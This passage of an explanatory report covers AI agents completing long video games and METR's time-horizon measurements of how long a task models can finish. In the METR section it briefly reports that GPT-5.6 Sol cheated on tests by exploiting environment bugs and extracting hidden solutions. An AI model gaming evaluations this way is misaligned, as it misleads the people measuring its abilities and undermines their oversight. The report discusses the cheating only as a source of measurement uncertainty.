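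Jin and colleagues compared SAGA with five other language-model agents, then removed parts of SAGA one at a time. They ran each version 10 times for up to 150 turns on the same map. The overall score is Freeciv's own measure of how well a civilisation is doing.

| Agent | Overall score | Technologies | Buildings | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 60.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
| Chain of Summarization | 47.8 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 24.4 |
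| HIMA | 43.7 | 10.8 | 3.2 | 28.9 |
| Optimus-2 | 41.5 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 35.9 |
| Mastaba | 39.0 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| EpicStar | 35.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 23.1 |
| SAGA without descriptions of surroundings | 45.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 38.3 |
| SAGA without look-up tools | 30.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| SAGA without regular reviews and goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.5 |

SAGA had the highest average score, but its lead was statistically significant only over Optimus-2, Mastaba and EpicStar. Its lead in buildings was significant over all five systems it was compared with. That is the clearest sign that it invested more in the long term, although it also had the strongest military on average.

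The regular goals seem to have supported this investment. When the team removed them, SAGA acquired fewer than half as many technologies and buildings, but its military became slightly stronger. According to Jin and colleagues, the planner abandoned research partway through and switched cities to other production before they had finished a building.

These tests do not isolate the benefit of separating the planner from the controllers. The team rebuilt all five rival agents with the same six controllers to make the comparison fair, so every agent in the table has that separation. None of the ablations merges SAGA's separate plans into one. SAGA's descriptions of the surroundings also contain information that the rivals did not receive. Without these descriptions, SAGA's average score was slightly below Chain of Summarization's, so better information may account for much of SAGA's lead.

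Human experts also supplied some of the strategy. They wrote the prompt for each role, including advice on what to pay attention to and how to set a good goal. Jin and colleagues say that a language model cannot do these jobs reliably without such guidance.

The team also tested a module that writes lessons after each game for use in the next. Over five games on the same map, SAGA's score rose from 57 to 90, Chain of Summarization's from 35 to 80 and HIMA's from 31 to 81, while EpicStar's fell from 23 to 17. For the agents that improved, experience of earlier games made a bigger difference than the choice of planner had in the main comparison. SAGA also improved between its first and fifth games on other maps.

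### Prepared choices in Pokémon Red

Two attempts at Pokémon Red in September 2026 show how much the available choices can matter. In this role-playing game, the player trains creatures, explores a region and fights other trainers. At the end, the player must beat four strong trainers called the Elite Four, and then the Champion.

Both attempts used Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. A program sends Jev a description of a situation and a set of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* explains that Jev keeps no memory between requests, so the program has to describe the situation again every time. Kumari's *What is Jev?* (2026) reports that TypeSafe expects language models to handle complex tasks while models like Jev make the small, repeated decisions within them.

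Andrew Boyd, who runs a company that sells software for building AI agents, announced his attempt on 17 September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*. His harness gave Jev a list of options with relevant facts, and Jev picked one. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* cites Boyd's account that Jev beat the Champion on 23 September.

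Jev had a lot of help during the game. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, monitored the game log. When Jev got stuck, Opus changed the options or the way the harness described them. Viewers also sent tips, and the useful ones went into the options. The harness's list of changes has 474 entries, most of which describe a failure and its correction. That is about 80 a day if all of them were made during the six-day attempt.

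With only the options to go on, Jev repeated its mistakes. It walked into a closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder in a cave 124 times in ten minutes. A model without memory may well repeat a failed choice if the next description looks the same and does not mention the failure. The corrections let the system learn from such mistakes even though Jev did not remember them.

Christian Mathiesen made the other attempt. In his first version, Jev chose which buttons to press, and it "never left Pallet Town", where the game begins. He then changed the harness to read the game's memory and list the legal options for Jev to choose from. On his project page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen writes that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line introduces an advertisement for his company's guidance software, but it fits his other statements about the design.

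Boyd's success and Mathiesen's early failure are not a controlled comparison, because their harnesses differed in other ways. The failure with buttons also doesn't show that Jev cannot plan, because Jev cannot see the screen and may not have received enough information to find its way out of town.

Nobody has measured how much of the planning each part did. Most of the long-term planning probably happened outside Jev, because the harness decided which options to offer, Mathiesen's guide showed where to go, and Opus, Boyd and the viewers supplied solutions when Jev got stuck. Jev still had to choose among the options thousands of times. A useful test would be to rerun Boyd's final harness with a program that chooses at random in place of Jev. If that program also finished the game, even if it took longer, Jev's choices would have mattered more to how fast Jev finished than to whether it finished.

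### Who or what chose the subgoals?

A layered system's score depends on the people or programs that prepared the subgoals, the part that chose among them, and the part that carried them out.

| System | What prepared the subgoals | What chose among them | What carried them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | its programmers | hand-written rules | hand-written routines |
| Layered NetHack network | AutoAscend's programmers | a network that imitates AutoAscend | smaller networks |
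| TextStarCraft II agents | the environment's developers | a language model | scripts |
| SAGA | a language model, with advice from experts | the same language model | the same language model in six roles |
| Boyd's Pokémon run | the harness, with corrections from Claude Opus 5, Boyd and viewers | Jev | the harness |

With a list of prepared subgoals, a model can complete a long game by making a series of fairly short decisions. Success then shows that the model chooses well enough from the list, but not that it could have worked out the subgoals or their order by itself. In the earlier example with 1,000 button presses, each choice among four buttons is equivalent to answering two yes-or-no questions, so the whole sequence requires 2,000 answers. Twenty choices among four options require only 40, and whoever wrote the options has settled the other 1,960. These counts don't measure difficulty,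 because walking down a corridor takes many presses but little thought, while the single decision of where to go may take a lot.

In TextStarCraft II, researchers can change only the language model, and the wide range of results suggests that the model's strategic choices matter. Mathiesen instead kept Jev and replaced buttons with prepared options, so his result is stronger evidence about the options than about Jev. Some Minecraft agents write their own options as programs, and their results are better evidence that a model can devise subgoals as well as choose among them.

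## Can current agents finish whole games, and is fast control still a weakness?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, could list the gym leaders of Pokémon Red in the order a player has to beat them. But while playing, it got stuck in places such as Viridian Forest, an early maze, sometimes for days, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Early language-model agents often knew sound strategy but failed at moving, aiming and timing. Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders* reports that Jing-Wen Yang, who leads a language-model team at Tencent Games, still described a divide between "knowing what to do" and "doing it" in August 2026.

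By December 2026, agents had finished Pokémon Blue, Portal, Minecraft and Cyberpunk 2077. In the first three, the model didn't need fast control because the game waited for its input or a program made the fast movements. The agent that finished Cyberpunk 2077 played from the screen in real time.

### BALROG and VideoGameBench

*BALROG* (2024) tests language models on six games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them from easy to hard as BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld, BabaIsAI, MiniHack and NetHack. When the benchmark was released, the best models did reasonably well on the easier games but were far from solving NetHack, the dungeon game in which the hand-written program AutoAscend had beaten neural networks. The language models did worse when they received images as well as text.

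All six games wait for the player's next move, so slow answers can't explain these results. The drop with images suggests that the models had trouble using them, but NetHack also requires exploration and planning over tens of thousands of steps.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang and Griffiths, 2025) tested whether models could finish ten popular games from the 1990s in real time, given only the screen and a short description of the objectives and controls. The best score was 0.48% of the benchmark, and most attempts ended near the beginning of a game.

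VideoGameBench identifies slow answers as a major problem and includes a Lite version in which the game pauses while the model thinks. The best score on Lite was still only 1.6%, so the models must have other serious weaknesses, such as misreading the screen or losing track of where they have been. The leading models in these tests were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, so the scores don't show what later models can do.

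### What a slow answer costs

If a game runs at 60 frames a second and a model takes 3 seconds to answer, 180 frames pass before the model acts, and it acts on a screenshot that is 3 seconds old. The table shows the effect of this delay when an enemy is running at 5 metres a second and the model takes a new screenshot only after each action.

| Time per decision | Frames that pass | Decisions in ten minutes | Distance the enemy runs |
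|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 12 | 3,000 | 1 metre |
| 1 second | 60 | 600 | 5 metres |
| 3 seconds | 180 | 200 | 15 metres |
| 26 seconds | 1,560 | 23 | 130 metres |

*LOLPlay* (2026) includes this delay in its test, which uses League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2. The match continues while the model writes its answer, so by the time the model clicks on an enemy, the enemy may have moved or the fight may have ended. The model would have to predict where everything will be when its action takes effect, because even an accurate reading of the screenshot may be out of date by then.

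*AutoPILOT* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much performance drops when a game doesn't pause for the model. It reports tests on 170 short tasks in 34 browser games. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, running in a harness called VISTA, completed 84.1% of the tasks when the game paused for each answer, but only 42.9% when the game kept running. The model and the tasks were the same, so nearly all of this difference must come from the lack of time.

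The AutoPILOT harness lets the model write small programs during play and hand control to them. In a game about catching falling objects, for example, a program could keep moving the player towards the nearest object while the model plans its next move. With this harness, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 82.9% of the tasks with the clock paused and 80.0% in real time, or about five fewer tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 also did better in real time with AutoPILOT, completing 67.6% of the tasks, compared with 41.2% with VISTA.

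Fast control was therefore still a weakness in late 2026 for general-purpose models that generate a separate answer for each action. They can compensate for much of this weakness by writing their own controllers, a form of hierarchical control. These tasks are too short to show whether such controllers also keep working through a game that lasts many hours.

Pausing also makes long games possible for a slow model. In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a 3D puzzle game, from start to finish. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the game stayed paused until Astra sent a sequence of inputs, then ran while software carried them out. Astra received screenshots and the position of the player's character. The recordings last about 24 hours, or about 2 hours with the pauses removed.

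Astra made 3,336 tool calls, averaging about 26 seconds each, of which roughly 2 were play. If the game had kept running between short bursts of movement, Astra would have stood still for about 24 seconds each time. That would do little harm in a quiet room, but it would matter near a gun turret or a moving platform. The run is good evidence that Astra could solve the puzzles and navigate in 3D, but it doesn't test Astra's reactions.

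In another run, Astra completed the first Orc area of World of Warcraft, a game that does not pause, in 40 minutes without dying. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Astra never saw a rendered frame. It wrote code that read messages from a private game server, looked up quests in the server's files and calculated routes from its navigation maps. The run shows how much a model can do in real time through software, but Astra avoided the problems of seeing and steering that a human player has to solve.

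### The Pokémon runs

Pokémon suits slow models because its battles are turn-based and the game waits for each button press. Failures in the game therefore have little to do with reaction time.

Anthropic's attempts at Pokémon Red began in 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. David Hershey, the project's lead developer, told Engadget that in the early days it was a big deal when Claude left the first house and found Professor Oak, who gives the player their first Pokémon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further and earned a third gym badge. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes that badge as noteworthy because reaching the gym's leader requires using a move called Cut and solving a puzzle with hidden buttons. But after more than a month of public play and several restarts, Claude still hadn't finished the game.

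Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a sister version of Pokémon Red with nearly the same content, on 2 May 2025. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, ran the attempt and kept changing the harness during it. He then stopped changing the harness and started a second run, which took half as long.

| Model | Game | Aids in the harness | Time | Outcome |
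|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pokémon Red | screen overlay, readings from the game's memory, notes | over a month, several runs | not finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Pokémon Blue | parts of the screen turned into text, with changes during the run | 813 hours | finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Pokémon Blue | the final harness, without further changes | 406.5 hours | finished |
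| GPT-6 Astra | Portal | pauses between inputs, screenshots, the player's position | about 24 hours | finished |

The second Gemini run is stronger evidence than the first because nobody could adjust the harness when the model got stuck. The improvement doesn't show how much the harness helped, since Zhang also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hours are also a poor measure of skill here because they depend on how fast the model answers, so a count of decisions would be easier to compare.

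The difference between Claude and Gemini may reflect their harnesses as well as the models. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, compares models more directly on Pokémon Red, although it reports gameplay scores, not completed games. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, DeepSeek R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9. All six small open models in the test scored 0, and so did OpenAI's o3-mini, even though it reasons before answering.

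Images caused fewer problems than in BALROG. GPT-4o scored 41.7 with text and images and 38.9 with text alone, and neither Gemini nor Claude did worse with images. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its actions and plan raised its score from 33.3 to 38.9. These gains are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Engadget's description of Claude's mistakes shows how an agent can get stuck in a game that allows unlimited thinking time. Claude often misread the pixel art, so Hershey let it read the game's memory. It also saw nothing between decisions, so if it entered several steps and the character walked into a tree, it found out only from the next screenshot.

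Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also spend hours acting on a wrong guess, though it did this less than earlier models, which according to Hershey could continue "forever". In one promising run, it didn't recognise that it had to talk to a character named Bill to advance the story, and it got stuck in a loop it never escaped.

In another run, Claude struggled to get out of a cave called Mt. Moon. It deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center they used. This was a clever way to escape, but Claude then wrongly concluded that it had crossed the cave and deleted all its cave notes, which it still needed. The Vending-Bench agent misjudged its progress in a similar way when it mistook a planned delivery for a completed one.

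### Four agents finish Minecraft

Minecraft runs in real time, and earlier programs needed a great deal of training or recorded play just to collect a diamond. A language model can avoid part of this difficulty by writing programs that act for it. *Voyager* (2023) describes a GPT-4 agent that played this way. Its prompt included functions that the researchers had written for jobs such as mining a type of block, smelting ore or killing a monster, so people had already prepared many of the useful subgoals.

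In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) of Google DeepMind removed those prepared functions. They put four agents in a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The instructions contained no Minecraft strategy and left the agents to divide the work among themselves. The agents had a general-purpose coding agent's tools, a shared memory and the game's chat. A fifth agent monitored the run without playing.

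The agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, an open-source programming library. It reports a character's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and provides basic commands such as digging, placing a block, crafting and attacking. An added pathfinding tool calculates routes around obstacles. For example, an agent could write a program to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, and Mineflayer would handle each step and swing of the pickaxe.

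Mineflayer also gave the agents information that human players don't have. It listed exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, even behind solid rock, and exposed the dragon's internal state. The agents never had to recognise an object on a screen or aim with a mouse.

The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and agents had a program running only about 40% of the time. Slow responses still took up the rest, as the agents read results, thought and wrote the next program. They reduced the danger during these gaps with code that stayed active between programs, such as a loop that kept a character afloat in water.

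To reach the dragon, players collect blaze rods from a dangerous dimension called the Nether and ender pearls from creatures called Endermen. They use these materials to make Eyes of Ender, which lead them to an underground stronghold. Twelve eyes open the stronghold's portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

| Time into the run | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 42 minutes | portal to the Nether open |
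| 5½ hours | 15 ender pearls collected |
| 10 hours 46 minutes | stronghold located |
| 13 hours 17 minutes | portal to the End open |
| about 21 hours | a way found to destroy the crystals that heal the dragon |
| 27 hours 14 minutes | dragon defeated |

Some of the play shows problem-solving. An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated where their paths crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and only 43 metres from the stronghold's portal room.

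The agents also built their own options as they played. They kept 42 helper functions available between programs, and 655 programs included code to avoid a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. This is better evidence that a model can devise subgoals than a run in which it picks from a finished list. However, Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training, so the agents did not have to discover the order of the steps.

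That knowledge didn't always lead to good decisions. Ten crystals in the End keep restoring the dragon's health, and destroying them is a standard part of the fight. After opening the portal, the agents took about eight hours to work out that they could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside the pillars. Destroying all ten took another 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. Much of the delay came from attacking the dragon while it could still heal, though faster reactions would probably have helped in the fight.

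### How much the Minecraft run proves

The team wrote 2,783 programs before the dragon died, and 22% of them ended in an error. The four characters died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. They could keep playing because a dead Minecraft player returns to a bed or starting point, whereas a single death ends a game of NetHack. Other players can also recover the dead player's items if they arrive in time. When one agent drowned carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, a teammate collected them two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared.

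The agents therefore reached a distant goal by recovering from mistakes. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which repairing most errors lengthens the tasks an agent can complete as much as avoiding those errors would.

Faldor and colleagues set the game to Easy, which reduces damage from monsters and keeps players from starving to death. They report one run, the first they launched. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that wins only 5% of its games could also win its first. The server also restarted six times, each time from a recent save.

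The team found no sign that the agents looked up a guide during play. None of the programs inside the game made a network request, and no web source appears in the chat or the monitoring agent's report. But the agents had a web-search tool outside the game, and checking the game programs alone would not reveal whether the agents used it.

DeepMind's claim to be first is narrow, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge two earlier dragon kills. In one, a planner and a separate model that selected actions played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world that speedrunners use. In the other, the AI Bengineering project had Claude Opus 5 use 37 high-level tools built for Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives the details.

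| | Claude Opus 5 | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared software | 37 high-level Minecraft tools | Mineflayer with pathfinding |
| Difficulty | Normal | Easy |
| Time to kill the dragon | 3 hours 56 minutes | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Tool calls or programs | 388 tool calls | 2,783 programs |
| Deaths | 1 | 605 |
| Estimated cost | $93 | $520 at an introductory price |

One agent with ready-made tools, playing on a harder setting, was about seven times as fast as four agents without them. The models and worlds differed, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. Still, such a large gap is consistent with the results from NetHack and Pokémon, where well-prepared actions made a long game much easier. The Gemini run is stronger evidence that agents can prepare such actions themselves, though doing so takes a lot of time and involves many mistakes.

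Faldor and colleagues compare the agents' 27 hours with the median of 45 hours that human players take to complete the main story. However, the four agents played for about 109 hours between them, so the comparison is less favourable than it first appears.

### Playing from the screen with Lumine

Faldor and colleagues consider it much harder to play from pixels with a keyboard and mouse than through Mineflayer. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, calls real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode".

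*Lumine* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that plays under these conditions. Its developers trained a relatively small vision-language model, with 7 billion parameters, to control games directly. Lumine receives five images a second. For each image, it writes the keyboard and mouse actions for the next 200 milliseconds in six steps, so the controls can change 30 times a second.

Lumine writes out its reasoning only when it needs to, because reasoning before every action would take too long. Its developers also optimised how the model runs, which made it respond about 25 times faster.

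The model learned most of its skill at moving and fighting from people. It first learned to imitate 1,731 hours of human play in Genshin Impact, a large open-world role-playing game. It then learned to connect actions with written instructions from another 200 hours of recordings, and when and how to reason from another 15 hours. After this training, it completed more than 80% of short tasks, which lasted from ten seconds to several minutes.

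Lumine finished a story in Genshin Impact that takes people about five hours. Without further training, it also completed the first chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail, which is about as long. These tasks were much longer than OpenAI Five's 45-minute matches, but they required following a story rather than beating skilled opponents.

Its successor followed in December 2026. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the new agent completed the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a long action role-playing game, in 23.7 hours and finished Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. The agent plays in real time on one consumer graphics card, which also runs the game.

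| | Lumine | Lumine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded play used for training | 1,731 hours of Genshin Impact, plus smaller sets | over 10,000 hours from 134 games |
| Recent images in memory | up to 20 steps, about 4 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Longer memory | earlier reasoning | earlier reasoning over several minutes |
| Longest story completed | about 5 hours | 23.7 hours |

Lumine 2's memory works on two timescales. It keeps the last 24 seconds of images, about 120 at five a second, which let it detect that a door did not open or that an enemy ran behind a wall. It keeps older events in a record of its reasoning and actions with at most 15 entries, according to HeadTopics' summary of Kaneko's (2026) article *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*. An entry might show that the agent is looking for a way into a building, even after the street outside is no longer in its recent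 images.

This memory covers only a tiny part of a 23.7-hour run, in which Lumine 2 issued about 427,000 batches of actions. Lumine 2 could still finish because Cyberpunk 2077 stores much of the necessary information. The game displays the current objective, marks the destination on a map and saves progress and equipment. Its designers have divided the story into subgoals, much as the prepared options did in the Jev attempts at Pokémon Red. In the original Pokémon Red, a player has to work out the next step from conversations and exploration, which may be why one missed conversation with Bill could stop Claude.

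Lumine 2 also completed Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was absent from its training data, so it could not have simply memorised the expansion's missions and places. This is weaker evidence that it can adapt to an unfamiliar game, because the expansion keeps the original's controls, menus and combat style. Unseen games such as Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero are a harder test. Zou reports hours of meaningful progress in them but no finished story.

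### Does memory now limit Lumine 2 more than control?

Lumine 2's developers conclude from its repeated failures that weak memory for what it has seen and weak *in-context learning* now limit it more than low-level control does. In-context learning means changing behaviour in response to new information without further training. An agent that cannot do this might lose to the same boss many times because it does not learn from each defeat which attack to avoid.

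The completed stories support part of this view, since an agent that couldn't steer, aim or use menus would not get through a day of Cyberpunk 2077. The memory design also makes such failures likely, because the agent loses anything from an hour earlier unless the game still shows it.

The evidence on control is more mixed. The team measured close combat, shooting, menu use, navigation and driving in games such as Counter-Strike 2 and Forza Horizon 5. All five skills improved during the main training on recorded play, but HeadTopics reports that further training lowered the shooting score while improving most other tasks. Kaneko also writes in the article's headline that performance depends on the game and the agent can be rather clumsy.

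Finishing a game's story doesn't require excellent control. A player who loses a fight in Cyberpunk 2077 can load a recent save and try again, so an agent with mediocre aim may still reach the end. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the published material contains no success rates for individual games and no counts of retries. Those numbers would show how often poor control slowed the agent. Aiming and timing could still be the main limit in a match against a skilled human, where the agent can't reload after losing a fight.

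The team's conclusion also applies to a model that has learned from thousands of hours of play. At five decisions a second, 10,000 hours contain 180 million examples of what to do next. General-purpose models have no comparable practice with a keyboard and mouse, and their performance can still drop sharply when the clock keeps running, as GPT-6.1 Sol's did, from 84.1% to 42.9%. Training can therefore remove much of the weakness in fast control, but a more capable language model does not automatically gain the skill.

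Other researchers could test the memory claim directly by giving Lumine 2 a longer record of past events, leaving its controls unchanged and counting how many of the repeated failures disappear. The team has released the model's weights, training recipe and gameplay data, so they would have what they need to run the test. When Faisal wrote about the release a few days later, nobody had independently reproduced the results.

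The game company miHoYo has built a similar agent, Gamer, with researchers from the National University of Singapore and Tsinghua University. Playground.ru's *miHoYo создала ИИ, способный самостоятельно проходить Honkai* reports that Gamer also receives five images a second and uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse. In demonstrations, it completed story missions, puzzles and battles in Honkai: Star Rail, including minigames that test timing. These demonstrations make it more plausible that a trained model can handle real-time control, but they come from one of miHoYo's own games and do not replicate Lumine 2's day-long runs.

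## How long a task can agents complete outside games?

The hours an agent spends on a game depend partly on how fast the model answers. For work outside games, METR's time horizon instead measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. According to press accounts of METR's results, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week by late 2026. OpenAI and Google give their own agents research tasks, and one estimate is that the agents reliably complete only those up to 9 to 16 minutes long.

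### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

1. METR collects tasks that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours, mostly in programming, machine learning, data analysis and cybersecurity.
2. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take. Where it has no successful attempt to time, it estimates how long the task would take.
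3. Each model attempts the tasks repeatedly, which gives a success rate for every task.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones in a smooth S shape. If t is the human time and h is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

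where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. Setting it to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h · 4^(−1/β). With β = 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a flatter curve it is an even smaller fraction.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein explains that METR takes the geometric mean of people's completion times on successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7.

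One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the file most likely to contain a password. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could do this. An intermediate task is to write a 20- or 30-line script that processes a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one perhaps half an hour. One of the longest tasks in the original set is to repair a neural network's internal representations of words, which are in scrambled order. Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do this kind of work reasonably well.

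### What task length stands for

Task length measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs. A model with a five-hour horizon may take twenty minutes or all night to finish a task that takes a person five hours. The horizon describes only tasks like those in the test, so it doesn't mean that the model can do any five hours of a person's job.

METR measures tasks by how long they take people who already have the relevant expertise. Rein told AXRP that METR tries in this way to leave out background knowledge and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. He contrasted this with most benchmarks, which treat a question as hard if few people can answer it, even though models now solve mathematics olympiad problems while still failing at some everyday errands. The number of actions is close to a task's horizon in the sense of dependent decisions.

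The time a person needs for a task only loosely matches the number of actions it takes, because a person can also spend hours on one difficult idea. One of METR's tasks requires the model to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of data. Rein said this depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

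Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a related problem. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it in about the time another person takes to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, even though the equation seems harder. In 2025, the cognitive scientist and language-model critic Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected more broadly that human time is not a universal scale of difficulty for machines. METR's best reply is its finding that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds on METR's own tasks. This justifies the scale for those tasks, but human time could be a poorer guide to difficulty in other kinds of work.

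### From half a minute to half a day

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 50% horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. They reached 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours.

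By that point METR was running out of difficult tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most tasks in the original measurements took people 8 hours or less, and even the enlarged set of January 2026 was nearly saturated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in that set take 16 hours or more. Fitting the curve used to estimate a model's time horizon requires both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. With too few failures, almost any high value for the horizon fits the data.

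The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she points out that METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long they take humans. She still thought the result made her January forecast, a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, look much too conservative.

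Cheating makes some measurements even less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats those attempts, and that METR considers none of these values reliable.

### The update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version of METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

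*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

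The new doubling time is close to the one implied by the individual results. If a work week is 40 hours, the increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, implies a doubling about every four months. This check is rough because METR changed the tasks in between and "about a work week" is imprecise. The uncertainty is probably wide, as it was for Opus 4.6.

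Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. This is hard to avoid because timing people is expensive. To time three experts on each of 50 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts would fail.

### How much do errors in the human times matter?

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If METR overestimates every task's time by 50%, every model's horizon is also 50% too long, but the doubling time stays the same because the ratio between older and newer models' horizons doesn't change. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

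The horizons themselves were less stable. METR's standard method leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

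The measured doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task. Suppose METR's estimates are proportional to the true time raised to the power 1.2, so that it overestimates long tasks more than short ones. A doubling of the true horizon would then look like an increase of 2^1.2, or about 2.3 times, and a true doubling time of 4.3 months would appear as 3.6. METR could instead underestimate long tasks if it gave the hardest ones to its strongest people, who finish them unusually fast. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

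In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the human sample more harshly, calling it exceedingly small and biased because it consists largely of METR's peers. Rein reasons in the podcast that a person picked at random would not normally do such work, so timing one would reveal little about it. This answers part of the criticism, since it justifies choosing experts, but it doesn't justify choosing so few. Still, a 2.3-fold error is small next to the 180-fold rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The criticism does more to weaken any claim about exactly how long a task one model can complete.

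### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR's two horizons can also be used to test whether agents fail at a constant rate. Under that model, which Ord applied to METR's data, the 80% horizon is always about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but the measured ratios are much lower. The figures below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) for o3 and GPT-5, and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* for Claude Opus 4.5.

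| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

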